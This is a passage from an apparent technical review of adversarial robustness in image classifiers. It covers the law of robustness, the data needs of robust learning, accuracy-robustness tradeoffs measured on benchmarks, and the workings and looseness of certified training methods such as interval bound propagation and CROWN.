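The proof is essentially a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and a single function has Lipschitz constant L. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means smooth functions are nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional input distribution. The function therefore cannot often take values near both +1 and −1, and the probability that it is near the less frequent of the two is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, so one of them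 is likely to fit only if N is at least of order nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke compared their predicted parameter count, nd, with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they call highly speculative. The networks' robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. If the effective dimension d is between 15 and 150, rather than the 784 pixels, nd is between one and ten million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and one billion.

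The noise assumption is essential, because without noise a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. Even with noise, a model does not need the extra parameters if training stops when its training error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite the early stopping results of Rice and colleagues as support.

The assumption about the input distribution also matters. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) obtain a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution, without assuming isoperimetry. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound places almost no restriction on the model.

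### Why width can be necessary and still do harm

The law of robustness gives the model size needed to fit noisy data smoothly, but a smooth exact fit can still predict poorly, as Bubeck and Sellke's own construction shows. With about nd parameters, they place a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, as high as that input's target, and set the function to zero everywhere else. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a new input almost always lies about 1.4 from every training input, outside all the bumps. The function therefore fits the training data exactly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but predicts zero for almost every new input.

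A very wide random features model behaves similarly under adversarial training. The slope it needs to memorise the targets shrinks in proportion to √(n/N), so extra width makes the exact fit smoother, as the law suggests. But the objective then favours memorising the targets over learning the linear function. A narrower network that does not fit every training target can have a small slope and predict better.

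The two results also measure perturbations on different scales. Hassani and Javanmard's inputs have length about √d. Rescaling them to length 1 reduces the attack budget from ε to ε/√d. Multiplying this smaller budget by the law's lower bound gives a change in the prediction of order ε√(n/N), so keeping the change moderate requires N to be comparable to n rather than nd.

More and colleagues connect the law to the gap between robust training error and robust test error, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant L and squared training error T. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε can change any prediction by at most Lε, so the adversarial risk on the training set is at most (√T + Lε)². On new data it is at least σ², since no model can predict noise. Therefore

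$$\text{adversarial risk on new data}-\text{adversarial risk on training data}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt T+L\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

For an exact fit with σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust error is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. A smoother exact fit has a larger guaranteed gap, because the bound on its training error is lower while its error on new data still cannot fall below the noise variance σ². A good model can therefore have a large gap, and a low robust training error is poor evidence that a model is good.

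More and colleagues then ask how smooth a model can be if its training error is below the noise level. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the n^(1/d) bound. When they consider only functions with a small adversarial loss, the bound also depends on ε and, for a fixed ε, levels off at a value proportional to 1/ε as n grows. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters unless they add an assumption such as isoperimetry.

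General bounds on overfitting also do not prove that width must hurt. Some earlier bounds for adversarial training grow with a network's width and depth, but *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the extra complexity caused by the attack can be bounded independently of both. Experimental results are also mixed. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which larger networks were much more robust, while Hassani and Javanmard cite one in which wider networks were more accurate but often less stable under perturbation.

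## What more training data changes, in theory and in image networks

A training set large enough to learn an accurate classifier can be far too small to learn a robust one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ. Each entry of μ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature has standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). The learner averages $y_ix_i$ over the training examples and uses the result as its weights.

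If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), a single example gives a standard classification error of at most 1%, however large d is. About ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, are enough for a low robust error against ℓ∞ attacks with ε up to 1/4. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing under these attacks. At a fixed ε, robustness therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by between √d/log d and √d. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, these factors are 6.9 and 55, ignoring ε² and the unknown constants.

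### One example or fourteen

Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of μ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4.83. Each entry of one example then has almost five times as much noise as signal. The example still classifies well because the score adds up 3,072 products, in which the signal contributions all have the same sign and the noise mostly cancels.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel out in this sum, because positive and negative weights both add to it. After one example, the average absolute weight is about 3.9, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by almost 2 per feature, while the signal adds an average of 1.

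Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n. The attacker loses the upper hand roughly when σ/√n falls to 1/ε, which means n is about ε²σ², and σ² is proportional to √d. For this example, the margin formula gives:

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 41% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 5% |
| 14 | below 0.01% | 1% |

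A classifier with μ itself as its weights has practically zero error on both unperturbed and adversarially perturbed inputs. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict here, and the only difficulty is a shortage of data. The result concerns only robust error, so it does not imply that adversarial training reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

To show that other methods also need more examples, Schmidt and colleagues treat μ as random. Let m be the best guess for μ given the n training examples. If every entry of m is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from each new input of class +1 and add m to each input of class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has only the training data, so every classifier is wrong half the time. A typical entry of m has size √(n/(σ² + n)), but the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times as large, which produces the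 logarithm in the bound.

In the example above, the largest entry of m is about 0.75 after one training example, so an attacker limited to 0.5 cannot use this strategy. When the noise is set so that one example gives 1% standard error, the proof rules out robust learning from one example only if the data has more than roughly 27,000 dimensions. For data with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, a better method than averaging might need fewer than 14 examples.

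### Black and white pixels

The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the form of the data as well as its dimension. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the sign typical of its class slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for low error on unperturbed data, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes any attack with ε below 1, so with this step one example is enough for robustness too.

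Adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work on colour photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed many more training images to reach any given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, the largest of the three datasets, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results support the prediction that standard accuracy takes less data than robust accuracy. They cannot test the √d rate, because the dimension of each dataset is fixed and nobody knows how its classes are distributed.

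### Inputs without labels

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that most of the extra examples need no labels in the same Gaussian model. They used the self-training procedure described earlier, with both stages learning by averaging, as above.

Mistakes in the pseudo-labels do limited harm. If a third of them are wrong, the average still contains a third of the class mean, and more inputs reduce the noise around it. The size of the weights doesn't affect the predictions, so the remaining signal only has to outweigh the noise. Carmon and colleagues' method needs no more labels than standard learning, although their proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding guarantee for labelled data.

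Irrelevant inputs have a larger effect on how much data is needed. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to the two classes and the rest are noise, the proof requires twice as many relevant inputs, and therefore four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

SVHN is a clean test because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Carmon and colleagues removed those labels and added the images to the 73,000 in the main training set. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 photographs from a larger collection. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of such photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. Its explanation for the limits of this approach, which fits the theory,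 is that images become less likely to show any of the ten classes as more are extracted from the collection.

### When more data raises the standard loss

So far the attack has been weaker than the signal. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, let the attack budget vary and followed the loss on unperturbed data as the training set grew. They again assume two Gaussian classes and ℓ∞ attacks, but they use the linear loss $-y\,\theta^\top x$ and restrict every weight to lie between −W and W. They report three regimes:

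- Against a weak adversary, with ε well below the class means, the loss falls with every added example.
- Against a medium adversary, with ε just below the means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. The rising stage can last arbitrarily long as ε approaches the means.
- Against a strong adversary, with ε at or above the means, the loss rises almost from the start and never recovers.

The medium regime rests on a mistake in the formula for the trained weights. Let $u_j$ be the average of $y_ix_{ij}$ over the training set. The adversarial loss from feature j is

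$$-\theta_ju_j+\varepsilon|\theta_j| ,$$

so the best weight has size W and the sign of $u_j$ if $|u_j|$ exceeds ε, and is zero if it does not. Min and colleagues instead give the features below ε a weight of size W with the opposite sign to $u_j$. For $u_j$ = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, that weight is −1 and its adversarial loss is 1.5, whereas a weight of zero has no loss at all.

For one feature with mean μ > 0 and W = 1, the correct weights give an average margin on new data of

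$$\mu\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

The linear loss is minus this margin. If ε is below μ, both terms grow with n, so more data always helps. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the margins are:

| Budget and formula | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.9, published weights | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
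| ε = 0.9, correct weights | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ε = 1.5, correct weights | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The strong regime remains after the correction. With few examples, noise pushes the average of some features above ε, so adversarial training gives them a weight, usually with the right sign. With more data, the averages approach the true means, which lie below ε, and adversarial training drops these features. This conflict between accuracy and robustness exists even with unlimited data, but a small sample hides it.

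The strong regime also occurs without the linear loss. Min and colleagues construct a problem that counts errors directly. In each of many separate columns, points of the two classes lie 2μ apart on opposite sides of a line, and the classifier may choose a different boundary for each column. When ε is above 2μ, defending a training point requires moving the boundary past the opposite point, which the classifier then gets wrong. Columns without training points keep the correct boundary, so the error grows with every example. Their simulations of support vector machines and one-feature regression also have a weak and a strong regime. For the support vector machine, the loss was already rising at ε = 0.7, although each feature had a class mean of 1.

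A simulation with one feature provides some separate evidence for a medium regime. The learner picked the threshold with the fewest errors under attack, and for attack budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, its standard error rose and then fell as training data increased. Nobody has shown that this pattern persists with many features.

### A gap that widens before it narrows

Adversarial training can improve with more data and still fall further behind standard training. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study this gap, measured as the difference between the two methods' losses on unperturbed data, in the same Gaussian model with the linear loss. They use the same incorrect weights, but here the error only doubles the gap and does not change when the gap grows or shrinks.

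With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the corrected gap is 0.03 for one training example, 0.32 for ten, 0.31 for a hundred and 0.06 for a thousand. Standard training depends only on the sign of each feature's average, while adversarial training also depends on whether that average exceeds ε, which takes more examples to determine when the two are close. If ε is greater than μ, the gap never closes.

When all features have the same mean and variance, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap widens at least until n reaches

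$$\max\left\{\tfrac32,\ 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 .$$

For weak features with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 1, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' example, that is about 1,700 examples when ε is half the mean and about 5,100 when ε is nine tenths of the mean.

The CIFAR-10 gap that Raghunathan and colleagues measured has roughly this shape. In their smallest samples, however, adversarial training sometimes had a slight advantage. The theory does not allow for this, because in this model adversarial training is never more accurate on average. The strong regime is harder to look for in photographs because it depends on the strength of individual features, which nobody can measure directly from an image.

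### Where image networks stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the standard accuracy of its 186 models with that of normally trained networks. The newest of these models dates from 2024. The errors of the most robust one on each benchmark are:

| Benchmark and attack | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Lowest standard error of any network |
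|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 6.4% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 4.5% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 24.9% | 30.4% | 55.2% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 21.2% | 16.7% | 37.9% | 9.0% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a standard error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, measured with a weaker attack. Later networks have reduced both errors by at least half, so at least half of the early network's standard error was not necessary for its robustness.

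The last column exaggerates the remaining gap, because the most accurate networks have different designs and some were trained on far more data. Bunzel also compared each robust model with published results for a normally trained network of the same design. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks that could be matched exactly, standard accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average with adversarial training, and 2.2 points lower in the best case. For the 30 ImageNet models, the average loss was 8.5 points. These comparisons are not controlled experiments. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe, which may make the loss look too small.

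Network size explains only part of the differences on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of several robust models on the same 1,000 validation images:

| Network (year of publication) | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 (2022) | 26 million | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 (2022) | 46 million | 75.3% | 47.0% |
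| XCiT-L12 (2022) | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T (2023) | 29 million | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | 50 million | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B (2022) | 88 million | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B (2024) | 88 million | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Within a family, the larger network has higher standard and robust accuracy, though the differences in standard accuracy are small for a sample of 1,000. The two Swin-B networks have the same size and design, but the later one's robust accuracy is 14 points higher and its standard accuracy about 4 points higher. Whatever changed in its training made a bigger difference than quadrupling the size of an XCiT.

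### Generated images and a predicted ceiling

The largest gains on CIFAR-10 came with images made by generative models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues measured what such images contribute. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with formulas such as

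$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where N is the number of parameters and n the number of images. The first two terms vanish as the network and the training set grow. The floor E remains, and both B and E are smaller when the generated images look more like real ones.

The fits implied that earlier work had used networks that were too large and training sets that were too small. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and an accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6%, with a standard accuracy of 93.1%. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% standard accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% and 93.3%.

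Standard and robust accuracy rose together in these runs, as expected if a shortage of data had been limiting both. But a shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. The largest training runs so far used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the predicted limit is an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude.

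Bartoldson and colleagues found a possible reason for the ceiling when three of them classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The three averaged 90.5% accuracy across all the attacked images, assuming that people would classify the rest correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed any clear object or showed one of the wrong class. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

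Invalid images can occur even though Yang and colleagues measured a wide separation between classes, because an attacker only has to make a photograph look like something else, not turn it into another photograph in the dataset. Three judges from the same team are too few to estimate the number of invalid images precisely, and the close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

The scaling formulas predict robust accuracy and a training loss that combines the standard and robust objectives, but not standard accuracy by itself. They therefore can't show whether more generated images would eliminate the remaining drop in standard accuracy. Answering that would require standard training of the same networks on the same generated images, which Bunzel's baselines do not include.

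### A claim to have harmonised the two goals

Changing the training objective has helped much less than adding data. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues presented a method that they describe as effectively harmonising accuracy and robustness. It is based on a finding about training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations applied to these images barely affected the network's final robustness, and the right reduction improved its standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations applied to the remaining images removed much of the robustness.

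The method therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for the images near the boundary. It also adds a penalty that makes predictions change evenly between two attacked versions of the same image. Wang and colleagues compare it with other robust methods and not with standard training, but Bunzel's baselines supply the missing column for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Adversarial training: standard / AutoAttack accuracy | New method: standard / AutoAttack accuracy | Standard training: standard accuracy |
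|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% | 93.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% | 96.0% |

On the smaller network, the method recovers 0.8 of the 10.1 points lost to adversarial training. On the larger one, it recovers almost nothing but makes the network slightly more robust. A second version of the method reaches 52.1% under AutoAttack on the larger network, but its standard accuracy drops to 82.8%, so choosing between the versions still means trading accuracy against robustness. The results suggest that the method modestly improves this tradeoff, but they do not show that the tradeoff has been eliminated.

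### When attacks made networks more accurate

Adversarial training has sometimes raised standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that it did so when there were very few labelled images, most clearly on MNIST, and that the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. This agrees with the MNIST results of Raghunathan and colleagues, which shrinkage may explain. Chen and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Stutz and colleagues in which training on attacked images improved accuracy as long as the attacks kept the images in their true class.

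The best-known gain with a full-sized training set comes from AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Many networks rescale their internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and these statistics differ between original and attacked images. AdvProp rescales the signals from original and attacked images separately during training, then uses only the settings for original images afterwards. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 percentage points. AdvProp was designed to improve accuracy rather than to defend against attacks, so this result does not show that a network can resist strong attacks without losing accuracy.

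Such gains remain rare and small among networks trained for defence. Bunzel could match 184 robust models with a normally trained network. The largest advantages in standard accuracy for the robust models were 0.40 points on CIFAR-10, for a model trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, and 0.39 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses a baseline of a related design, and both advantages are small enough that a different training recipe could explain them.

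## How certified training bounds the worst case, and why the bounds are loose

A PGD attack can miss the worst allowed perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two. Certified training avoids this problem by bounding the loss over all allowed perturbations, but the bound has to be quick to compute because it is needed at every training step, and bounds that are quick to compute tend to be loose.

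### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside the network with an interval that is certain to contain it under every allowed perturbation. For an ℓ∞ attack, each input starts with its own value as the centre μ and with radius r = ε. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit outputs max(z, 0), which never falls as z rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval. At the output, the worst-case margin over another class is the lower end of the true class's score minus the upper end of the other class's score. If every such margin is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Training computes the loss on these worst-case scores.

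In this example, a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.3), and its margin is twice the first unit minus the second. The input is (1, 0.4), and ε = 0.1.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and radius before ReLU | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Interval before ReLU | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Interval after ReLU | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 |

The interval lower bound on the margin is therefore 2·0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is positive, so the prediction is certified. The true minimum is 0.7, because the first unit is lowest when x₁ is small and the second is highest when x₁ is large, and no single input can do both. The logistic loss is 0.29 on the original input, 0.40 on the worst perturbed input and 0.47 at the interval bound.

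IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier certified method. But the bounds are so loose at the start of training that IBP needs a careful schedule. Gowal and colleagues raise ε slowly from zero and minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case losses, gradually giving the worst-case loss more weight.

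### Cancellation and dimension

Intervals do not record how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference, which is always zero. At x = 1 and ε = 0.1, each unit has the interval 0.9 to 1.1, so IBP bounds the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. If the network added 0.1 to the output, the score would be positive for every perturbation, but IBP couldn't prove it because its lower bound would be −0.1.

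In high dimensions, this loss of information can be enormous. A normalised Hadamard matrix has entries ±1/√d and perpendicular rows. For d = 4, one version is

$$H=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying this matrix twice returns the original input, so an input change of at most ε leads to an output change of at most ε. IBP multiplies the radius by the absolute row sum, d·(1/√d) = √d, at each application:

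$$\varepsilon\ \to\ \sqrt d\,\varepsilon\ \to\ d\,\varepsilon .$$

The radius after one application is correct for each coordinate taken alone. With d = 4, raising all four inputs by ε moves the first coordinate by 2ε but leaves the other three unchanged. The interval box also contains the point where all four coordinates have moved by 2ε, which no input can produce. The second application bounds the outputs for the whole box, including that point. The matrix turns a cube, and IBP encloses the turned cube in a larger upright one. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) calls this the wrapping effect. With 1,024 inputs, as in a 32×32 grey image, and ε = 8/255, the final interval extends 32 units in each direction, although pixels range only from 0 to 1.

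Random weights cause less dramatic cancellation, but the effect compounds with depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs, divided by the IBP radius. For a linear network with one hidden layer of m units and random Gaussian weights, this ratio is about √(π/(2m)) when both radii are averaged over the weights. The true effect of an input on an output is a sum of m terms with random signs, so it grows like √m. IBP adds the absolute values of those terms, so its bound grows like m. With 500 hidden units the ratio is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. With six layers and at least 500 units in each hidden layer, it is more than 5,000 times too wide.

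### What the bound does to the weights

For a linear network with hidden weights W and output weights v, the IBP margin and the exact worst-case margin differ only in where the absolute values go:

$$\text{IBP: } y\,v^\top Wx-\varepsilon\sum_j\sum_k|v_kW_{kj}|,\qquad \text{exact: } y\,v^\top Wx-\varepsilon\sum_j\Big|\sum_k v_kW_{kj}\Big| .$$

The exact formula is the ℓ1 penalty from the opening section. IBP instead penalises every path from input j through hidden unit k to the output, including paths that cancel. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking weights, using fewer paths, or giving all the paths between an input and an output the same sign. In the Hadamard example, replacing both matrices with the identity would leave the function unchanged and reduce the radius from dε to ε.

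Mao and colleagues prove that the bounds of a network with one hidden layer are exact for every input box only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. If no weight is zero, exact bounds leave only 19 of the 100 signs in a map from ten inputs to ten outputs free. Such a network can't compute both the sum and the difference of two numbers and still have exact bounds. A hidden layer that only copies its inputs avoids this restriction, but it adds nothing to the computation.

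IBP training makes the bounds much tighter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.80 after IBP training, but standard accuracy fell from 81% to 63%. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a nearly exact but very slow verifier on their IBP-trained networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP bounded the error at 8.2% and the verifier at 8.1%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the bounds were 68.4% and 68.0%. IBP is therefore hardly loose by the end of training, but the weights that make it tight also make the network less accurate.

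### Relaxations that keep track of the input

Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the input. They need to approximate only the ReLU units that the perturbation might switch on or off. Let l and u be the computed lower and upper bounds on a unit's value before ReLU. If u ≤ 0, the unit is dead and outputs zero for every allowed perturbation. If l ≥ 0, it is active and passes its value on unchanged. If l < 0 < u, it is an unstable neuron, and the graph of its output against its input bends at zero.

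A convex relaxation encloses the bent line in a larger region without dents. The smallest such region is the triangle

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z\le\frac{u}{u-l}(x-l),$$

where x is the unit's value before ReLU and z its output. Finding the worst output that the triangles allow takes a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, and researchers must solve more of them to obtain l and u for every unit. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, cite an experiment that used 10,000 processor cores to do this for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

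Cheaper methods use one line above the bend and one below, which gives a formula for the bound:

- Wong and Kolter's convex outer adversarial polytope is a region that contains every output the perturbed inputs can produce. Their fast bound on it is equivalent to enclosing each bend between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l).
- CROWN keeps the same upper line and chooses either z ≥ 0 or z ≥ x as the lower one, whichever gives the smaller region.
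- CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, takes l and u from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound. This makes it much faster.

For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle has area 1.5, the CROWN region 2, the region between parallel lines 3, and the IBP rectangle 12.

These methods are exact for both cancellation examples above when all the units are active. They substitute x for each unit's output, so the identical units subtract to zero and the two Hadamard matrices multiply to the identity. At x = 0 the identical units become unstable. The true output is still zero, but with ε = 0.1 the triangle and the parallel lines bound it by ±0.05, and CROWN and IBP bound it by ±0.1.

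A smaller region for each unit therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter bound for the network. For one IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues obtained an upper bound on the error of 10.7% with IBP, 65.3% with CROWN and 97.8% with the convex outer polytope. Unlike IBP, CROWN and the polytope can allow negative ReLU outputs. IBP training has also adapted the weights to the kind of approximation error IBP makes.

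### Why training removes unstable neurons

With parallel lines, each unstable neuron adds an uncertainty of −lu/(u − l), which is 0.75 for l = −1 and u = 3. Later weights multiply this uncertainty and carry it to the output. It disappears when either l or u reaches zero, so minimising the bound pushes the neuron towards being always on or always off.

IBP favours dead units in particular. An interval of radius 0.2 keeps that radius if the unit is active, shrinks to 0.15 in the unstable unit of the first example, and shrinks to zero if the unit is dead. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most neurons are dead in IBP-trained networks, whereas more than 95% are unstable in a normally trained one. Dead units block the training gradient as well as the perturbation, so they may not recover. The paper proposes an activation function that can go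 flat at either end. This gives a unit two ways to become insensitive, which may let the network represent more.

Removing unstable neurons costs expressive power because a ReLU network is nonlinear only where units switch. If every unit is stable around an input, the network is linear throughout that input's perturbation set. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is stable at x only if

$$|w^\top x+b|\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

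For a unit with weights spread evenly over d inputs to be stable, the input must lie at a Euclidean distance of at least ε√d from the unit's switching point. For the 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, that distance is about 1.7. If pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, this would be about seven standard deviations of the unit's score. The unit could then be stable at all the training images only by being on for all of them or off for all of them, so it would add no nonlinearity. Real pixels vary together, which gives some units a much wider range of scores, and a unit that depends on only a few pixels requires a smaller distance. But a unit that combines weak evidence from many pixels is hard to certify.

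A bound can be tight even when some neurons are unstable. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-dimensional problem with unstable neurons in which the parallel-line bound is exact for every example of one class. They therefore penalise the mismatch between the relaxed solution and the values the real network computes, rather than penalising unstable neurons. In all their experiments, this raised certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a verifier proves both correct and robust.

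### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and found that tighter ones generally led to lower certified accuracy. Tighter bounds would be expected to train better networks, since they penalise the network less for errors it can't make. The paper also proves that if one relaxation is tighter than another for every network, a perfect optimiser would reach at least as high a certified accuracy with the tighter one.

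| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

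The tightness score adds up how much each relaxation could certify on a normally trained MNIST network over a range of budgets. It differs from the ratio used by Mao and colleagues. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact substitution for stable ones, so it is always at least as tight as IBP, yet it produced worse networks than IBP in every test. IBP did worse in only one of the six comparisons, where CROWN-IBP scored 0.7 points higher on a set of clothing images.

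Jovanović and colleagues blame the shape of the training loss, and first point to its jumps. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, one weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest true output is 1, and IBP gives exactly that bound. CROWN also gives 1 while w is at or below zero. Just above zero, CROWN changes its lower bound on the ReLU from 0 to x + w. Its bound on the output then drops from 1 to almost 0, and a gradient computed before the jump does not reflect this drop.

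The other problem is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift all first-layer weights by an amount t along the gradient and write the final bound as a function of t. With IBP, this function is piecewise linear. The parallel lines have slope u/(u − l), so each layer divides one expression in t by another, and the result is a ratio of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 units each, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. High-degree ratios can have many poor local optima, where gradient descent gets stuck. The bounds from parallel lines never jump, but training with them still gave poor results, which supports sensitivity as a separate cause.

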